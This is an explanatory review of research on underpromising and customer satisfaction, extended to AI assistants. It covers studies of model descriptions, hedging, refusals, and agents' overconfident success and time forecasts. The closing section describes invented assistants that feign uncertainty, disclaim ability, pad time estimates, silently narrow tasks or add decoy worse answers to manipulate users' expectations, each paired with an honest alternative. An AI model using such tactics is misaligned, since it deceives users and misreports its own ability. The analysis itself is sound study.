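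These are ratings of a person's conduct, and people may not give a waiter or a website the same credit for being reliable. If the ratings do carry over, they can be used to estimate the effect of underpromising. Suppose someone can make either an accurate promise, which they will break with probability q, or a modest one, which they will always exceed. In the ratings given at the time, the accurate promise averages 4(1 − q) − 3q, or 4 − 7q, and the modest one gets 3, so the modest promise is rated higher only if q is above one in seven. In the later ratings, the accurate promise averages 3 − 5q and the modest one gets 3.5, so the modest promise is always rated higher, but by only half a point if the accurate one is certain to be kept.

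Gneezy told PsyPost that she thought of Amazon, whose packages always arrived earlier than promised, and of how she didn't appreciate it. She had presumably come to expect early delivery.

Topaloglu and Fleming (2017), in *Under-promising and over-delivering*, tested the strategy in three experiments that varied customers' expectations, who created them and how the service turned out. Whether it worked depended on who had created the expectation and on each customer's mental threshold. Exceeding the promise brought a significant benefit with customers who came to the firm expecting more. With customers whose threshold the firm had already passed, keeping the promise was as effective as exceeding it. These customers may be judging the service by a normative expectation of what it should be, which a modest promise doesn't change.

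### Where high expectations raise satisfaction

The evidence so far mostly concerns time, which is easier to judge than competence. The most informative experiment on competence is the restaurant simulation in *When Do Customers Get What They Expect?*, though its results support a different conclusion from the one its designers drew.

The 129 participants read three online reviews that either praised or criticised the competence of a restaurant's staff. They all then watched the same video, just under two minutes long, of a waitress serving two guests. Half were told to pay close attention and had a 15-second pause in the middle to think about what they had seen. The others had to count how often the guests made eye contact, which left them little attention for the service.

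Among the distracted viewers, good reviews improved perceived performance by 0.58 points, and this in turn raised satisfaction by 0.25. That is assimilation, or what *When Do Customers Get What They Expect?* calls a placebo effect. Among the attentive viewers, good reviews raised neither. But good reviews also had a direct negative effect on satisfaction of 0.44 points, through disconfirmation, and the analysis treats this as the same for both groups. Adding the two effects gives the net result of raising expectations:

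- distracted viewers: 0.25 − 0.44 = −0.19
- attentive viewers: −0.15 − 0.44 = −0.59

By these estimates, bad reviews led to higher satisfaction in both groups, though distraction reduced the advantage. The estimates are rough, since the direct effect narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = .057). Still, a placebo effect can be real but too weak to make high expectations the better choice.

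In the paper's cinema survey, the researchers asked customers how actively and accurately they had followed the film. High expectations went with higher overall satisfaction among those who had followed it least or moderately, but with lower satisfaction among those who had followed it most closely. People who enjoy a film also tend to follow it closely, so this measure of attention partly reflects satisfaction itself.

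The same paper used a European airline's sales records to compare 3,704 customers' spending in the year after a flight with the year before. The customers stated their expectations before the flight and reported afterwards how much effort they had put into evaluating it. Expectations had no significant effect overall. Higher expectations predicted growth in spending only among customers who had made almost no effort to evaluate the flight, scoring below about 1.7 on a six-point scale. Among those who had made the most effort, higher expectations predicted less growth, though this result was again just short of significance. Spending is a useful check on ratings, but the airline had not set anyone's expectations, and travellers who expect a lot may differ in other ways from those who don't.

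Across the literature, high expectations usually go together with high satisfaction, but the correlation Schiebler found is smaller in studies with stronger designs. It was .40 in surveys that asked about both expectations and satisfaction afterwards, .27 in surveys that recorded expectations beforehand, and .18 in experiments. Schiebler expected this pattern because people who liked a service may remember having expected more of it than they did.

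The average correlation of .18 is still positive, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from .13 to .24, so chance is unlikely to explain it. In an experiment with two groups of equal size, a correlation of .18 means the group with high expectations ended up about 0.37 standard deviations more satisfied. Schiebler concluded that businesses can profit from overstating their performance.

However, results varied widely around the average. More than 90 percent of the variation among all 82 samples in the meta-analysis, and about half of the variation among the experiments, was beyond what sampling error would produce. Some experiments could therefore have found a clear gain from low expectations even though the average effect was in the opposite direction. Another of Schiebler's results is stronger evidence against the theory, which predicts that disconfirmation falls as expectations rise.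 Across 47 samples, the correlation between the two was slightly positive, at .12, so people who had expected more were, if anything, a little more likely to say that the service had beaten their expectations.

Research on public services has produced similar advice. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *The Expectancy-Disconfirmation Model and Citizen Satisfaction with Public Services*, call the model the predominant approach to explaining citizens' satisfaction. *Expectations, performance, and citizen satisfaction with urban services* (2004) applied it to a survey of New Yorkers, and the results suggested that city managers should promote high expectations as well as good services. But residents of well-served districts may simply expect more, so raising expectations in a badly served district might have a very different result.

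### Conditions that favour a low forecast

How easily people can judge the result explains a good part of the disagreement. Patients could check a padded estimate against a clock, but the distracted viewers had little to compare with the reviews. On this evidence, a low forecast is safest when customers will see the outcome as a number, and riskiest when they must take quality partly on trust.

The gain from padding also depends on how predictable the service is. Much of it seems to come from turning late service into punctual service, which restaurant staff in Shepperd's first survey said was their aim. A provider that forecasts well and already keeps nearly all its promises has little left to gain.

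Customers must also stay long enough to be pleasantly surprised. Shepperd and colleagues point out that a clothing shop that advertised poor service would lose customers, unless it was the only one in town. In their field study, only one hostess tended to quote waits that were too short, averaging 21.7 minutes when the actual average was 23.7. She may have wanted to stop people from trying the restaurant next door, which some hosts in the later survey gave as their reason for choosing a low number.

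Low expectations can also make the outcome worse when it depends on the audience's effort. A surgeon who exaggerates the recovery time may make patients happier with a normal recovery, but those patients might have recovered faster with a more demanding goal. A coach who tells athletes to expect defeat could help cause it. Lowering expectations therefore does the least harm when people have no control over the outcome, as in a queue. Shepperd and colleagues predict this, but their studies could not test it because they were all about waits.

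People sometimes lower their expectations on their own. Kopalle and Lehmann reported in 2001 that consumers do this in order to be more satisfied later. Shepperd had earlier found that students' predictions of their exam scores moved from accurate to pessimistic in the moments before they learned the result. Someone who has already prepared for bad news has less room to lower their expectations, so a pessimistic forecast may have little additional effect just before an important result.

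Lowering expectations is also less effective when the audience already knows the speaker. Before the 2000 US presidential debates, Republicans publicly lamented George W. Bush's speaking skills and praised those of his opponent, Al Gore. Bush then performed capably and received a great deal of praise. Shepperd and colleagues suggest that the low expectations helped, and that the same tactic worked less well in 2004, after the public had heard him speak as president for four years. This is only an illustration, since nobody can rerun the debates with different expectations. Shepperd and colleagues also suspect that people who estimate waits avoid large exaggerations, because a wildly inflated estimate would look manipulative or drive customers away. The telephone line and the restaurants both kept their exaggerations below 15 percent on average.

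## Does it work when the thing being rated is an AI system?

Users can rarely check an AI assistant's answer as easily as patients can check how long they waited. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested whether what people hear about an assistant beforehand changes how they rate it. Each of the 162 participants, American workers on an online research platform, used one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Before starting, they each saw a web page giving a model's name, release year, and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of them saw the page for the model they were about to use. Another third saw the page for a stronger model from the same family, so someone about to use GPT-3.5 might read about GPT-5. The rest saw the page for a weaker one.

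Everyone then did three tasks with the model: reproducing a picture, writing to a furniture dealer about a sales job, and inventing funny phrases from sets of initials. They rated the model's usefulness and ease of use on a five-point scale and its intelligence on a seven-point scale, both before and after the tasks. These are the average ratings from before the tasks.

| Page the participant saw | Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | Intelligence (1–7) |
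|---|---|---|
| A stronger model (oversold) | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| The model they used (matched) | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| A weaker model (undersold) | 3.96 | 4.79 |

Compared with an accurate page, the page for a weaker model lowered expected intelligence by 0.54 points, while the page for a stronger model raised it by only 0.13. People may already expect so much of a well-known assistant that their expectations are easier to lower than to raise.

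The paper lists the first questionnaire before the web page. If participants answered in that order, the page can't have caused these differences. But the gap in expected intelligence between the oversold and undersold groups is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0009), so the paper probably lists the steps in the wrong order.

After the tasks, the undersold group raised its ratings and the oversold group lowered them. The matched group's ratings also fell slightly. Morabito and colleagues report that the gap narrowed, but that oversold users still rated their model higher than undersold users did. Readers can't check this, because the paper charts how much each group's ratings changed but doesn't give group averages from after the tasks. If the gap did stay open, the two groups' changes added up to less than 0.25 points on usefulness and less than 0.67 on intelligence.

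### The level of a rating and its change

Underselling therefore produced the larger rise in ratings, but final ratings were higher after overselling. Which result counts as success depends on whether a developer measures the change in ratings or only the final rating. A company that asks for a star rating only at the end of a conversation can't measure the change, because it has no earlier rating for comparison.

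A rise is also weak evidence that underselling works, because someone who starts with a low opinion has more room to move up. Suppose two people use an assistant of quality 6, one expecting an 8 and the other a 4. The table applies the earlier model, with the same invented weights, to weak and moderate assimilation.

| Assimilation (a) | Expectation (E) | Perceived performance (P) | Change (P − E) | Satisfaction (S) |
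|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 | 6.4 | −1.6 | 2.56 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 5.6 | +1.6 | 3.44 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 7.0 | −1.0 | 3.10 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5.0 | +1.0 | 2.90 |

The person who expected a 4 always moves up, and the person who expected an 8 always moves down. But the undersold person ends up more satisfied than the other when assimilation is weak and less satisfied when it is moderate. So a developer can't tell from the direction of the change which description leads to better ratings.

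Morabito and colleagues asked about usefulness and intelligence, which are closer to perceived performance than to satisfaction. In the table, the oversold person always perceives the better performance. Assimilation therefore predicts that part of the gap between the groups will remain after use, but the remaining gap doesn't show which group was more satisfied. If the averages after use were available, dividing the remaining gap by the original one would give a rough estimate of a.

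### Expectations met, and the quality of the work

After each task, participants also said whether the model had fallen short of, met or exceeded their expectations. People who gave higher answers improved their impressions of the model more. Answers one standard deviation higher went with changes in usefulness and intelligence ratings that were 0.47 and 0.50 standard deviations higher, respectively. The corresponding figures for the quality of the work people produced with the model were −0.01 and 0.11, and neither was reliably different from zero.

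The figures of 0.47 and 0.50 mostly show that two measures of disconfirmation partly agree. One calculates it by subtraction, as the change in a person's impression, and the other measures it directly with a question about expectations, as Oliver preferred. Morabito and colleagues reply that the measures use different scales at different moments, and that one covers a single task while the other covers the whole session. Those differences make the agreement informative, but it doesn't show that meeting expectations raises the final rating.

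Improvements in people's impressions were not linked to the quality of their model. Each model appeared equally often with every page in its family, so people with better models did not start out expecting more. If they had noticed the better work, their impressions should have improved more. Either they didn't notice, or the measure of quality was too rough to show it.

GPT-5 scored each piece of work, and its scores were rough. On a sample, they correlated with the average of three human raters at 0.58 for the pictures, but at only 0.17 for the messages and 0.16 for the funny phrases. The human raters didn't agree much with one another either. Scores this noisy could hide a moderate link with people's impressions. They did pick up some real differences, since stronger models led to higher-scoring work (standardised coefficient of 0.44), while the page people had seen made no reliable difference.

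### Weak models can only be oversold

Overselling a model meant showing people the page for a stronger one in its family, and underselling meant showing the page for a weaker one, so the strongest model could not be oversold and the weakest could not be undersold. As a result, 36 of the 54 people in the oversold group used the weakest model in its family and 18 used the middle one. In the undersold group, 36 used the strongest model and 18 used the middle one.

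Part of the undersold group's rise may therefore be due to its better models. Morabito and colleagues ran a regression that held the model's strength constant, and found that the change still grew with the distance between the model people used and the one they had read about. The oversold group still gave higher ratings, which is more impressive because most of its members had used the weakest models. Only the middle models appeared with all three kinds of page, and 18 people saw each kind, which is too few to detect a modest effect.

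The pages also changed how people worked, most clearly when they were inventing funny phrases. Oversold users sent more, shorter messages with less time between them, as if repeating requests the model hadn't met. Undersold users sent fewer, longer messages, and more of these read like collaboration than like orders. The quality of the phrases didn't differ reliably between the groups. Undersold users became more confident in what they could do with the model, while the others became slightly less confident, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = .052). People who gained confidence also came to think better of the model, so low expectations might raise ratings partly by making users work harder and feel more capable. The study can't establish this, because people who enjoyed the session for any other reason would probably rate both the model and their own ability higher.

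### An earlier experiment with the opposite result

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, found that underselling led to higher ratings and not just a larger rise. In their main experiment, 140 people planned a holiday by chatting with what they believed was a bot. It was actually one of five customer-service workers, who answered from a fixed list of flights and hotels. Depending on their group, participants read that the bot was modelled on a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a trained travel assistant or a shrewd travel executive, and a fifth group read no comparison. The workers didn't know what each participant had read. The researchers excluded 13 other people who suspected that they were talking to a human.

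| Description | Expected usability (1–5) | Usability after use (1–5) | Willingness to keep using it (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low competence (toddler, teenager) | 2.41 | 4.02 | 4.25 |
| High competence (assistant, executive) | 3.10 | 3.58 | 3.42 |

The ranking of the groups reversed during the conversation. The difference in willingness to keep using the bot is about 0.7 standard deviations, roughly twice the average difference in the marketing experiments that Schiebler combined, and in the opposite direction.

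Khadpe and colleagues explain this by saying that users forgive fewer mistakes in a system they expect to be competent. But the people who read the high-competence descriptions also raised their usability ratings during the conversation, from 3.10 to 3.58. On average they were pleasantly surprised, though less than the others. The result looks more like a contrast effect among people who were all fairly pleased than like users penalizing the system for overpromising.

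A follow-up with 120 people tested five descriptions of the agent, ranging from toddler to trained professional. A sixth group read no description and rated the agent roughly as competent as a recent graduate. Willingness to keep using the agent was 4.42 when it was described as a toddler, 3.55 as a young student, 3.45 as a recent graduate and 3.35 as a trained professional. Moderately underselling the agent as a student therefore raised willingness by only 0.1 points over the accurate description, recent graduate. With 20 people in each group, the experiment couldn't distinguish that gain from zero, but the gain from the toddler description was large enough to detect. This fits Anderson's proposal that only large gaps produce contrast.

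The word "toddler" may have lowered the standard participants held the bot to, as well as their predictions of its performance, because nobody holds a toddler to a professional's standard. An assistant that says it might make mistakes would not necessarily get the same allowance.

Khadpe and colleagues also asked 80 new people how likely they would be to try each system, without letting them use it. High-competence descriptions averaged 2.95 and low-competence ones 1.50. The toddler description averaged 1.63, although people who had used the agent were most willing to continue when it was described that way. User ratings would not reflect this reluctance to try a system, which matters most for a company advertising a new assistant and much less for an assistant that lowers expectations once the conversation has begun.

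Warmth had a different effect from competence. People who read a warm description, such as the toddler or the trained assistant, were more willing to cooperate with the agent afterwards (4.23 against 3.85). They also typed more (about 101 words per conversation against 82) and talked for about four minutes longer. Warmth didn't make people significantly more willing to keep using the agent. Still, these results suggest that a company can present a system as both friendly and not very able, and benefit from each in a different way.

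Khadpe and colleagues end their paper by examining five real chatbots, including Replika, a companion app, and Tay, which Microsoft withdrew after users provoked it into antisocial behaviour. A separate group rated the competence implied by each bot's public description, and the researchers conclude that such descriptions might set the bots up to fail. But all five descriptions implied high competence, so implied competence can't explain why only some of the bots kept their users.

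### Preparing users for mistakes

Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, studied a scheduling assistant that really did make mistakes. It highlighted meeting requests in a user's email and offered to add them to the calendar. People in a pretest expected it to be right about 75 percent of the time, so the researchers set its accuracy at 50 percent to make sure it would fall short of expectations. They then tried three ways of preparing users before they started: stating the assistant's accuracy, showing examples of how it detected requests, and providing a slider that made it more or less likely to highlight a sentence.

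In two studies, with 150 and 400 participants, this preparation made people significantly more satisfied with an assistant tuned to avoid false alarms, and more willing to accept it. This version was less likely to highlight "Yesterday's meeting was good" as a request, but it missed more real requests, such as "How about lunch? Maybe 1:30?" Without preparation, users thought it was less accurate than a version tuned to avoid missing requests, although both were right half the time. Kocielnik and colleagues suspect that people care about how much work a mistake makes for them. Users can ignore a wrong highlight, but they have to find a missed request and schedule the meeting by hand.

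This is evidence for honest forecasts, not for underpromising. Telling people that an assistant is right half the time, when they had assumed three-quarters, corrects an inflated expectation. Under loss aversion, this part of lowering expectations should raise satisfaction most. The researchers didn't tell anyone that the assistant was worse than it was. They noted that earlier marketing experiments had relied on deception, and doubted that it would work as well for a product whose true performance users would discover through continued use.

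Some of the gain may have had nothing to do with expectations. A slider gives people control, which they may like for its own sake, and examples may help them use the assistant better. Stating the assistant's accuracy comes closest to changing only what people expect.

### When a description changes little

A low forecast can't affect ratings unless people believe it. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, found that a discouraging description of an AI system may not even lower expectations. Participants did two rounds of a task in which a letter flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second and they pressed a key to say which of two letters it had been. The researchers told them that in one round an AI system would adjust the pace to their stress, supposedly measured through electrodes on their fingers, but neither round used AI.

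Half the participants read that the system had improved people's performance and reduced their stress. The others read that it was unreliable and risky, and that it had made performance worse and increased stress. In the analysis of 64 people, both groups thought they did better with the AI. The average of their predictions beforehand and their estimates afterwards was about 142 correct answers out of 200 with the AI and 130 without it. The descriptions made no reliable difference to these numbers or to the usability ratings, which were 64.6 out of 100 after the negative description and 67.7 after the positive one.

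Perhaps people hadn't read the negative description properly. In an online follow-up, 90 people read it, and half had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. That half expected less of the AI than the others did, but still expected to do better with it than without it. Their average rating was 4.59 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant no difference, compared with 5.11 in the other group. They also expected to be faster with the AI. Only their predictions of how many answers they would get right fell to neutral.

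Only 27 of the 64 people in the laboratory said afterwards that they had fully believed in the AI, which weakened the experiment. Even so, participants were about 7 milliseconds faster and slightly more accurate when they thought it was on, so an expectation can change a person's own performance a little, as well as their opinion of the system. But the negative description hardly lowered expectations, so the study can't show what happens to ratings when expectations fall.

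Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, tried to raise expectations instead. "AI washing" means exaggerating the AI in a product, in this case an ordinary computer mouse. Twenty-eight students used the same mouse to click on targets in three rounds. The researchers described it as a plain mouse in one round, a mouse with predictive AI in another, and in the remaining round a mouse that used AI to read signals from a sensor under the student's other hand. To make this convincing, they staged a small technical fault while "connecting" to the AI service, and no student suspected the deception.

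| What the students believed | Expected performance (1–7) | Workload afterwards (0–100) | Usability afterwards (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mouse | 3.61 | 39.2 | 83.2 |
| Predictive AI | 5.57 | 37.6 | 82.7 |
| AI with a hand sensor | 5.64 | 35.7 | 73.3 |

Expectations rose by about two points, but this made no reliable difference to the later ratings or to the students' speed and accuracy. Usability dropped by ten points for the sensor, which looks like a contrast effect, but the drop was significant in one statistical test and not in a more suitable one. The students also had to keep one hand on the sensor, and the drop may simply reflect their annoyance at that.

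The ratings before and after also measured different things. Beforehand, students predicted how they would perform compared with using the other versions of the mouse. Afterwards, they rated workload and usability without comparing versions. In the interviews, many of them called the predictive mouse smoother or faster, so they seem to have still believed in the AI even though their scores didn't show it. The study also had only 28 people, so it can miss effects that would matter to a company with millions of users.

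Von Felten and colleagues describe earlier research on imaginary AI as mixed. In one experiment, people who believed an AI was adapting to them rated their performance higher before and after the task, though their actual performance hadn't improved. In another, merely mentioning AI made a game more immersive. Studies of productivity that used standard questionnaires found no difference.

### What could reconcile the results

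The results probably differ partly because the studies asked different questions. Morabito and colleagues asked how useful and intelligent the model was, and judgments about a system can drift towards what people already believed. Khadpe and colleagues asked whether using the agent had been frustrating, whether it had met the person's requirements and whether the person would continue using it. Those answers are closer to reactions to the experience, which a pleasant surprise should affect more. Neither team collected thumbs-up ratings, which could work like either kind of question.

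People's prior knowledge also limits what a description can do. Students have used a mouse for years, which von Felten and colleagues suggest may have kept their later ratings steady. In the letter task, participants seem to have trusted their general belief that AI helps more than a paragraph saying that this one didn't. The page for a weaker model did lower expectations in Morabito's study, perhaps because it gave a name, a date and scores next to those of better models. But the page's effect didn't differ significantly with how often participants used chatbots or how comfortable they were with AI. The study was too small to rule out a modest difference, but it doesn't support the idea that only newcomers respond to such descriptions.

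The task also mattered within Morabito's study. The table shows whether the model fell short of expectations (1), met them (2) or exceeded them (3).

| Task | Oversold | Matched | Undersold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a picture | 1.50 | 1.56 | 1.69 |
| Writing to the dealer | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.26 |
| Inventing funny phrases | 2.06 | 1.98 | 2.37 |

The pictures disappointed all three groups and the messages pleased them. Only the funny phrases produced a difference between groups that was unlikely to be chance. This seems to count against the idea that a contrast effect needs a result people can check, since anyone could compare their picture with the original but no one could prove that a phrase was funny. But the phrases came last for everyone, by which time any effect of the page they had seen could have built up. Most undersold users also had the stronger models, which were clearly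 better at phrases but no better at pictures. The undersold group's 2.37 may therefore reflect good models as much as low expectations.

Khadpe's agent was played by a competent human with a narrow job, so it easily exceeded what people expect of a toddler. Even people who expected a professional found it easier to use than they had predicted. Users could see the scheduling assistant's mistakes in their inboxes, and there the gain came from lowering their expectations to match its actual performance. A low forecast seems most likely to raise satisfaction when the system is good, the forecast is far below its actual performance, and the user can see the difference.

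Nearly all this evidence comes from single sessions with paid participants, who had to use the system regardless of what they had read about it. Regular users form their expectations from the system's answers, so an assistant would have to keep those expectations low through what it says in each conversation.

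## How can an assistant lower expectations during a conversation?

An assistant can lower expectations by hedging an answer, disclaiming ability before it starts, padding an estimate, narrowing the task, or showing its result beside a worse one. Some of these moves change how good the user expects the result to be. Others change the standard the user compares it with, or whom the user blames if it fails. Each has an honest version, often in nearly the same words, because assistants have real limits that users need to know about.

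### Hedging an answer

In a hypothetical exchange, Omar asks how long his landlord has to return the deposit. The assistant almost always gets such questions right, but it replies that it isn't sure, that the limit might be 30 days, and that he should check. This does little to lower his expectations before he gets the answer, because the hedge arrives with it. It mostly shifts the blame to Omar if the limit turns out to be 14 days, because he was warned and didn't check. The same hedge would be honest from an assistant that often got these questions wrong, especially if it explained why, for example that the limit depends on where he lives.

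Hedges make users less keen on the assistant. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But...*, had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers adapted these answers from Microsoft's Copilot so that half were right. One group saw only confident answers. For two other groups, a random half of the answers opened with a hedge, which was personal in one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems") and impersonal in the other ("It's not clear, but it seems").

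| Measure | No hedges | Personal hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the engine | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Confidence in its answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Willingness to use it (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |
| Own final answers correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |

All four differences between personal hedges and no hedges were statistically significant, but none of the differences between impersonal hedges and no hedges were. Ratings of the engine's trustworthiness barely changed. Kim and colleagues did not ask about satisfaction, but the drop in willingness to use the engine suggests that a personal hedge would lower an immediate satisfaction rating.

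Accuracy rose even though the hedges were placed at random and so gave no information about which answers were wrong. The table allows a rough estimate of what happened. Let R be the share of right answers that people accepted and W the share of wrong answers they accepted. Since half the answers were right, agreement is (R + W)/2 and accuracy is (R + 1 − W)/2, so W equals agreement minus accuracy plus one half. Personal hedges therefore cut W from about 67 percent to about 52 percent, while R stayed above 90 percent. People seem to have taken the hedge as a reason to check. They reported searching the internet themselves for 34 percent of the personally hedged answers and 23 percent of the unhedged answers in the same group.

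This benefit depended on a poor search engine. People with no AI got 74.2 percent of the questions right, so the hedges mostly undid the harm from using the engine. If an assistant is right 95 percent of the time, the same hedges would lead users to check answers that needed no checking.

Small changes in an assistant's opening words can greatly change how often people rely on its answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4 percent of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 percent after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92 percent after "I'm completely sure it's". The percentages come in steps of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little. When chat models weakened a claim themselves, they most often used "I'm not sure", which occurred 2,338 times.

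Mark Steyvers and other researchers at UC Irvine found that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models' answers, and judge it more accurately when the answers include uncertainty phrasing (UC Irvine, 2025). But the effect depends on how the uncertainty is marked. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment in which marking it word by word made people agree with the AI more, apparently without helping them find its errors, possibly because flagging a few words as doubtful made the rest look verified. Marking uncertainty for the answer as a whole made people less confident in their own final answers.

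An honest assistant should also hedge on the answers that are likely to be wrong. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed 210 people recordings of a puzzle game in which a person tells an AI which piece to place but can't see what the AI does. With the AI's original messages, participants accepted 78 percent of its wrong placements. The researchers then rewrote the messages to describe the chosen piece precisely and to hedge only on moves they knew were wrong. With these messages, participants accepted 36 percent of the wrong placements and still accepted 74 percent of the right ones.

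In another version, the hedges followed the model's uncertainty, which separated right moves from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. The hedges swayed participants but didn't improve their decisions, and Poelitz and colleagues concluded that such hedges can do more harm than good. An assistant that can't tell which of its answers are doubtful can therefore mislead users even when it hedges in good faith.

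### Disclaiming ability before starting

In another invented exchange, Dana asks for a cover letter. The assistant writes good ones nearly every time, but it first tells her that it isn't much of a writer and that she will probably have to redo most of the letter. It then writes a polished one. Unlike the hedge, this disclaimer comes before the work, so it can lower her forecast before she sees the letter. It may also lower her standard, as the word "toddler" probably did for Khadpe's participants. An honest assistant would describe its usual results and the likely weak point. For example, it might say that its first drafts are usually usable, but that it knows nothing about this employer and she should check the second paragraph.

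A disclaimer that replaces the answer, however, may lower satisfaction. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people judge a series of 18 responses, which included correct answers, false answers and, for most participants, refusals. People were most satisfied with correct answers, but they were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers less accurate than the correct ones.

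Giving a reason for a refusal raised satisfaction with it, but only if refusals were rare. Nahar and colleagues also found that occasional refusals did not earn a system credit for caution or make people trust its other answers more. People with a strong need for definite answers gave especially low ratings to systems that refused. Lowering expectations seems to raise ratings only if the assistant then does the task.

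Dana's assistant underclaims, but language models overestimate their chances of success when researchers ask about them directly. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their probability of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks before trying it. Every model's estimates were too high overall. The overestimation appeared to be shrinking in newer Claude models, with no trend in the Llama or GPT families. The models answered without extended reasoning, so the result may not apply to systems that reason at length before replying.

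Agents, which work through a task in many steps, overclaim too. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models for the same kind of forecast on command-line tasks. The predicted success rate exceeded the true one by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, the best-calibrated model, and by 38 points for the small model Qwen3.5-9B. On harder tasks, the models lowered their forecasts, but their success rates fell further, so the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points.

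*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) collected agents' forecasts of their own success before, during and after the work. Some agents that succeeded 22 percent of the time predicted a 77 percent success rate, so they could have halved their forecasts and still overclaimed. Forecasts made before the work tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, although the agents knew less then. Asking agents to look for bugs in the work, instead of asking whether it was correct, gave the best-calibrated estimates.

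Researchers asked for these numbers, and an assistant may tell a customer something different. It could tell a researcher that its chances are 77 percent and tell Dana that it isn't much of a writer.

### Padding an estimate of time or difficulty

In a third invented exchange, Omar asks an assistant to enter 300 receipts in a spreadsheet. The assistant expects to need ten minutes but tells him forty, and adds that receipts are notoriously hard to read. It finishes in ten. The estimate changes his forecast of how long the job will take. The remark about receipts changes the standard he judges the work by, since people give more credit for a difficult job, and it gives the assistant an excuse if the totals are wrong. An honest assistant can still leave a margin if it states the margin, for example by saying that the job should take about ten minutes, and under twenty in nine cases out of ten.

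Current agents overestimate their own working time. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked two OpenAI agents and one Anthropic agent how long each of 222 tasks would take, then separately had the agents do the tasks with no time limit.

| Agent | Forecasts that were too long | Typical ratio of forecast to actual time | Median forecast | Median actual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
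| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 83% | 3 | 15 min | 6 min |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 66% | 1.4 | 15 min | 10 min |
| Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 63% | 1.3 | 15 min | 13 min |

Astra and Fable finished sooner than forecast in roughly two cases out of three, whereas people usually underestimate how long their own tasks will take. Padded waiting times pleased emergency patients most when 70 percent of waits were shorter than forecast. Because the two rates are close, someone who saw only the agents' record might suspect that they had learned to pad their forecasts.

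An assistant's long time estimates may be mistakes rather than attempts to lower expectations. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, points out that models learn from text how long tasks take people, but have no access to their own speed, which depends on the hardware and the network. On 68 short tasks, GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual time and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, underestimated, at 0.55 and 0.78 times. GPT-4o also overestimated after it had finished, when a long estimate could no longer make the work look early, giving 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8.

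This can't be the full account for newer agents, because they allow for their own speed. In a preliminary study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, agents gave estimates three to four times longer for a skilled human professional than for themselves. They still overestimated their own times, but by less than if they had repeated human times.

Checking an estimate against a clock won't expose padding if the agent uses up the extra time. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told agents to work for a full set period, Astra ended 63 percent of its runs within 5 percent of the requested time. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs they could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then ran a command to sleep until the time was up, and in another 74 it rechecked earlier work. This isn't evidence of deception, because the agents had been told to use the full period. But if Omar's assistant had slept for half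 an hour, its forecast of forty minutes would have looked accurate. He might not have seen any difference in the spreadsheet either, because asking agents to work about 16 times longer left the score unchanged on nearly two-thirds of the tasks.

### Narrowing the task

In a fourth invented exchange, Dana asks which of three job offers she should take. The assistant has all three contracts and could compare them fully, but it says it can only help with the pay and gives her an excellent comparison of the salaries. This mostly changes the standard, because she now judges the answer as a salary comparison. It also moves the blame, since the assistant can't be wrong about pensions if it never mentions them. An honest assistant would name the part it left out and give the true reason, for example that the third contract is missing. If the request were unclear, it would ask her how to narrow it.

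Assistants seem to ask for clarification too rarely and attempt too much. The three OpenAI models that Poelitz and colleagues tested on the puzzle game asked for clarification on 3.5 percent (GPT-4.1) to 16.7 percent (GPT-5) of the instructions. The share of wrong placements rose from zero with the most detailed instructions to 77 percent with the vaguest. When the researchers separately asked the models how uncertain they were, the models reported more uncertainty as the instructions became vaguer, but they usually placed a piece anyway.

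Nahar and colleagues cite a test of factual questions in which Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest rate of false answers among the questions it attempted, but declined 57 percent of the questions it should have answered. Anyone who counts only attempted questions would find that model very reliable, and would likewise find Dana's assistant fully accurate on salaries.

### Showing a result beside a worse one

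In the last invented exchange, Omar asks for a letter to his landlord. The assistant writes one, adds a second that is rude and badly organised, and recommends the first. The second letter only gives Omar something worse to compare the first with, and the assistant makes no prediction and shifts no blame. An honest assistant could instead offer two letters he might reasonably choose between, such as one firm and one friendly, with a line on the drawbacks of each. Showing his own earlier draft beside the new one is also honest, because he would otherwise have sent that draft.

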